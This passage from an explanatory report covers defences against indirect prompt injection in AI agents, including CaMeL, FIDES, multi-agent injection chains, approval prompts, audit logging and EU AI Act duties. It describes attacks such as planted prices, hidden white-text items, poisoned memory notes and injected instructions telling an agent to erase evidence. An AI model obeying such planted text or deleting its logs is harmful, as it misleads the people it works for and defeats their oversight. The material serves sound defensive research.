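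Outside text can still affect which of the planned steps the program carries out. If the manager asks the agent to pay any deposit the supplier requires, the program will include a payment that runs only if a deposit is required, and a false statement on Birch's page could trigger it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this branch steering and don't count it as a breach of the plan. The rule about tainted amounts could block the payment, but it would also block a genuine deposit whose amount appears only on the page.

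Tags can also miss this kind of influence. Suppose the program first sets the supplier to Alder, then changes it to Birch if Birch's page lists a three-year warranty. If it doesn't, the second line never runs and "Alder" keeps its trusted tag, even though the page's content determined the choice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) shows that CaMeL's tracking can miss a dependence on a branch that wasn't taken. CaMeL's strict mode, which also tags values by the conditions they depended on, is meant to catch more of these cases.

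Software can check every branch of a written plan before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues convert the program into a model of every path it could take and check each path against rules. For example, a company could require that no path contains a payment before an approval. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

### Labels that spread through the context

FIDES, a system from Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop instead of a plan written in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to all data, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from x and y gets the combination of their labels:

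label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. Only people allowed to read every source may read the result, so if Ana and Ben may read a contract and Ben and Carl may read a price list, only Ben may read a summary of both.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES hides it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or read the text itself. Reading it makes the planner's whole context untrusted from then on. Two basic rules decide which calls go through. A call with real consequences must come from a trusted context, and information may go only to recipients allowed to read it.

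If the purchasing agent opened Birch's page, it could keep reading but could no longer place an order. Instead of opening the page itself, it could ask the quarantined model to answer only "Alder" or "Birch". That answer carries at most log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information, which is too little for an instruction to pay a deposit, and a FIDES policy can accept such answers because their influence is limited. But the policy limits the amount of information that gets through, regardless of its importance, and here one bit settles the manager's whole decision.

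### Measured security and lost work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent without the rules. When FIDES hid untrusted text but didn't enforce its rules, 21 succeeded, and when it enforced them, none did. The researchers reviewed the successful attacks by hand and left out those that changed only the agent's text and not its actions, so we can learn little from the zero about whether injections skew the agent's answers.

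The rules also blocked a lot of useful work. These are the shares of ordinary tasks each agent completed:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing the variables. With the stronger model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

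The newest evaluation, published in October 2026, tests CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues show how such a system can fail even if every agent uses CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent has a database agent fetch information on job applicants, then asks a notification agent to send a summary to a colleague. An injection in the database ends up in the summary, which the coordinator pastes into its request. The notification agent's planner treats that request as its user's instructions and adds an e-mail to an outsider. Their improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately.

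They ran 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo with several agents:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

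GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test on its own, so CaMeL could only help such a model against other attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off the rules on tagged data, so they tested only how well CaMeL protects the plan. Those rules can sharply reduce an agent's useful work, which strict CaMeL more than halved in tests by Choi and colleagues.

How much these protections limit an agent depends mostly on whether it has to act on what it reads. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested a FIDES-based agent on web tasks, such as upvoting a post or writing a comment, that it could do without opening any untrusted text. No attacks succeeded, and the agent completed at least as many tasks as an unprotected one, which the injected text often confused.

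### What the purchasing agent's manager could rely on

Suppose the purchasing agent uses CaMeL, with a rule against payments based on untrusted data but no such rule for draft orders.

| Event | Does the design prevent it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Birch's page adds a payment nobody asked for | Yes | The plan contains no payment |
| Birch's page gets contracts e-mailed to a stranger | Yes | The plan contains no e-mail |
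| A forged price check makes the agent skip the price tool | Yes | The plan already includes that call |
| A false price makes Birch look cheaper | No | The comparison has to use prices |
| A planted passage gives the wrong warranty policy | No | The agent has to apply the policy it finds |
| The closing message leaves out Alder's faster delivery | No | The quarantined model can write a slanted summary |

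The agent could use a false price even though it calls the price tool. If the quarantined model receives the prices together with both web pages, it may use a forged figure from Birch's page. A safer plan would take prices only from the tool, but that doesn't help if suppliers enter their own prices in the tool's database.

The company could forbid any order whose choice of supplier depends on untrusted text. That would block orders based on the false price, but it would also block every legitimate order, because the manager wants the agent to compare the suppliers' offers. Labelling more sources as trusted would permit more orders, but the agent could then act on planted text. Costa and colleagues give a corporate database as an example of a trusted source, and a passage planted there would be trusted too. So would the memory note about Birch if the planner received it together with the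 manager's request.

### Approval prompts

When a rule blocks an action, the agent can ask a person to approve it. Too many requests lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve without reading. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals needed for the AgentDojo tasks that agents running on o3-mini completed. An agent that asked before every consequential call needed about 48. Asking only when a call broke a rule cut this to 32, and FIDES needed 19. Their agent, Prudentia, has access to the rules while it plans and needed about 17. It completed 59% of tasks without asking for approval, compared with 24% for the agent that always asked.

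No attacks succeeded in this test, partly because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that a person would reject every harmful call. Real people would need enough information to do that. A prompt reading "Allow the agent to create an order?" gives the manager almost no information about the order. A useful prompt would show the supplier, the quantity, the total of $37,600 and the fact that Alder's offer is $2,000 lower. It would also list the sources behind the choice and mark the two web pages as untrusted. The surrounding program, not the model, should fill in these details from the tool call and the labels. Kolluri and colleagues also recommend showing labels and origins but leave the design of such prompts to future work.

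Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a text instead of approving each action based on it. If an e-mail contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But that single decision is much riskier, because the person may unknowingly endorse an eleventh item hidden in white text, which the agent can then carry out without asking again.

### What a useful record contains

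For actions that the design permits, an investigator needs a record detailed enough to trace the choice and rerun it. For the order with Birch, it would include:

| Part of the record | What to store | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The document, version and author of each passage, and when the agent read it | Whether the three-year figure came from the approved policy |
| Context | The exact text sent to the model at each step, including any summary that replaced earlier text | Which texts could have affected the choice |
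| Tool calls | Arguments, results and errors | Which prices the agent received |
| Memory writes | The stored text, the time, and the sources in the context at that moment | Whether the note about Birch came from a real delivery or from Birch's website |
| Model | The version, settings and tool descriptions | Whether a rerun tests the same system |
| Approvals | What the person saw, and what they answered | Whether the manager knew that Alder was cheaper |

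The surrounding program should write this record and keep it where the agent can't change it, since injected instructions may direct the agent to delete evidence of what it did. Zhu and colleagues expect that agents in critical settings will need verifiable logging, along with guardrails and tools for interpreting their behaviour. One way to make a log verifiable is to include in each entry a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that altering an entry later creates a mismatch. Zhu and colleagues want oversight to cover the whole system, from its initial goal to its interactions and their outcome.

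A complete log is still too long for most people to use. The explanation packet proposed by Chaduvula and colleagues combines a readable account, the evidence behind it, and signals of how far to trust it. For the order with Birch, the account would be that Birch offers the three-year warranty the policy prefers. The evidence would include the policy passage, both web pages, the prices and the memory note. The signals could include the results of rerunning the agent without the note. If the agent then chose Birch much less often, the manager would see this beside the account and know that the account was incomplete.

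Chaduvula and colleagues used the packet to organise their own analysis but didn't test whether it helps people find errors. The packet's reliability signals can also be weak, for example if they come from another language model that has only read the log.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on high-risk systems, which include those used for recruitment, credit scoring and education. An agent that ranks job applicants would generally count as high-risk, but one that buys laptops probably wouldn't. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

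In this table, the middle column paraphrases the legal text and the last column is interpretation.

| Article | What the text requires | Would a log or the model's own account be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation | A good log probably would. The model's account would not, because it isn't a record of events |
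| 13, transparency | The organisation using the system can interpret its output and use it appropriately, with the help of instructions | A raw log probably wouldn't. An account could help if the instructions explain its limits |
| 15, robustness and security | The system resists outsiders' attempts to change its behaviour by exploiting weaknesses | Neither would, because this requires defences |
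| 86, individual decisions | People significantly and adversely affected by certain decisions can get a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | The text leaves this open |

For most systems, Article 12 doesn't specify what logs must contain, so a company could comply with it and still lack the exact context needed for a rerun. Other articles require companies to keep logs for at least six months, which may be too short if a poisoned memory takes effect later.

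Article 15 mentions training-data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model err. It doesn't name indirect prompt injection or poisoned knowledge bases. Its general wording about outsiders who exploit weaknesses probably covers both, but that is an interpretation.

Article 86 gives a rejected applicant a right against the employer that used the system, not against the company that built it. The article is in a different chapter from the other three, so it is less clear whether the postponement applies to it. Since it covers only high-risk systems, it may have little effect before December 2027.

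On a narrow reading, an employer could comply by explaining that the agent ranked the applicants, a recruiter made the final decision, and a missing certificate counted against this applicant. The log and the job criteria would support that explanation. On a broader reading, the "main elements" must be those that actually produced the decision. If the agent ranked the applicant low because of an old memory note, an explanation that mentions only the certificate would not comply, even if the model wrote the explanation and the certificate really was missing. The article doesn't specify how anyone should check which elements produced the decision.

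### Whether records and limits are enough

The narrow reading fits a wider view that accountability requires only good records and firm limits. Companies already use spending limits, receipts and approvals to account for purchases, without access to their employees' thoughts. An auditor can check whether payments followed a rule, but a requirement to give reasons may only produce plausible stories. Kolluri and colleagues also argue for fixed rules over constant human approval, but only for security. They acknowledge that such rules don't catch a model's own mistakes, such as misreading the task.

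The opposing view is that people also need a faithful account of why the model decided as it did. An agent that ranks job applicants has to let their CVs influence the ranking, so no rule can forbid that influence. The agent could reject someone for a bad reason without breaking any rule or leaving a gap in the log. Zhu and colleagues argue that hidden reasoning undermines accountability, especially in regulated fields, and that designers should build in transparency from the start.

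The first view is convincing for an unrequested payment, because the company can rule out the action without knowing why the model would have taken it. The second view is right that something is missing when an applicant is rejected or the agent chooses Birch, but the company can find it by rerunning the agent without the suspected text instead of relying on the model to supply it. This test requires the exact context and the same version of the model, so it is no longer possible once the provider retires that version.
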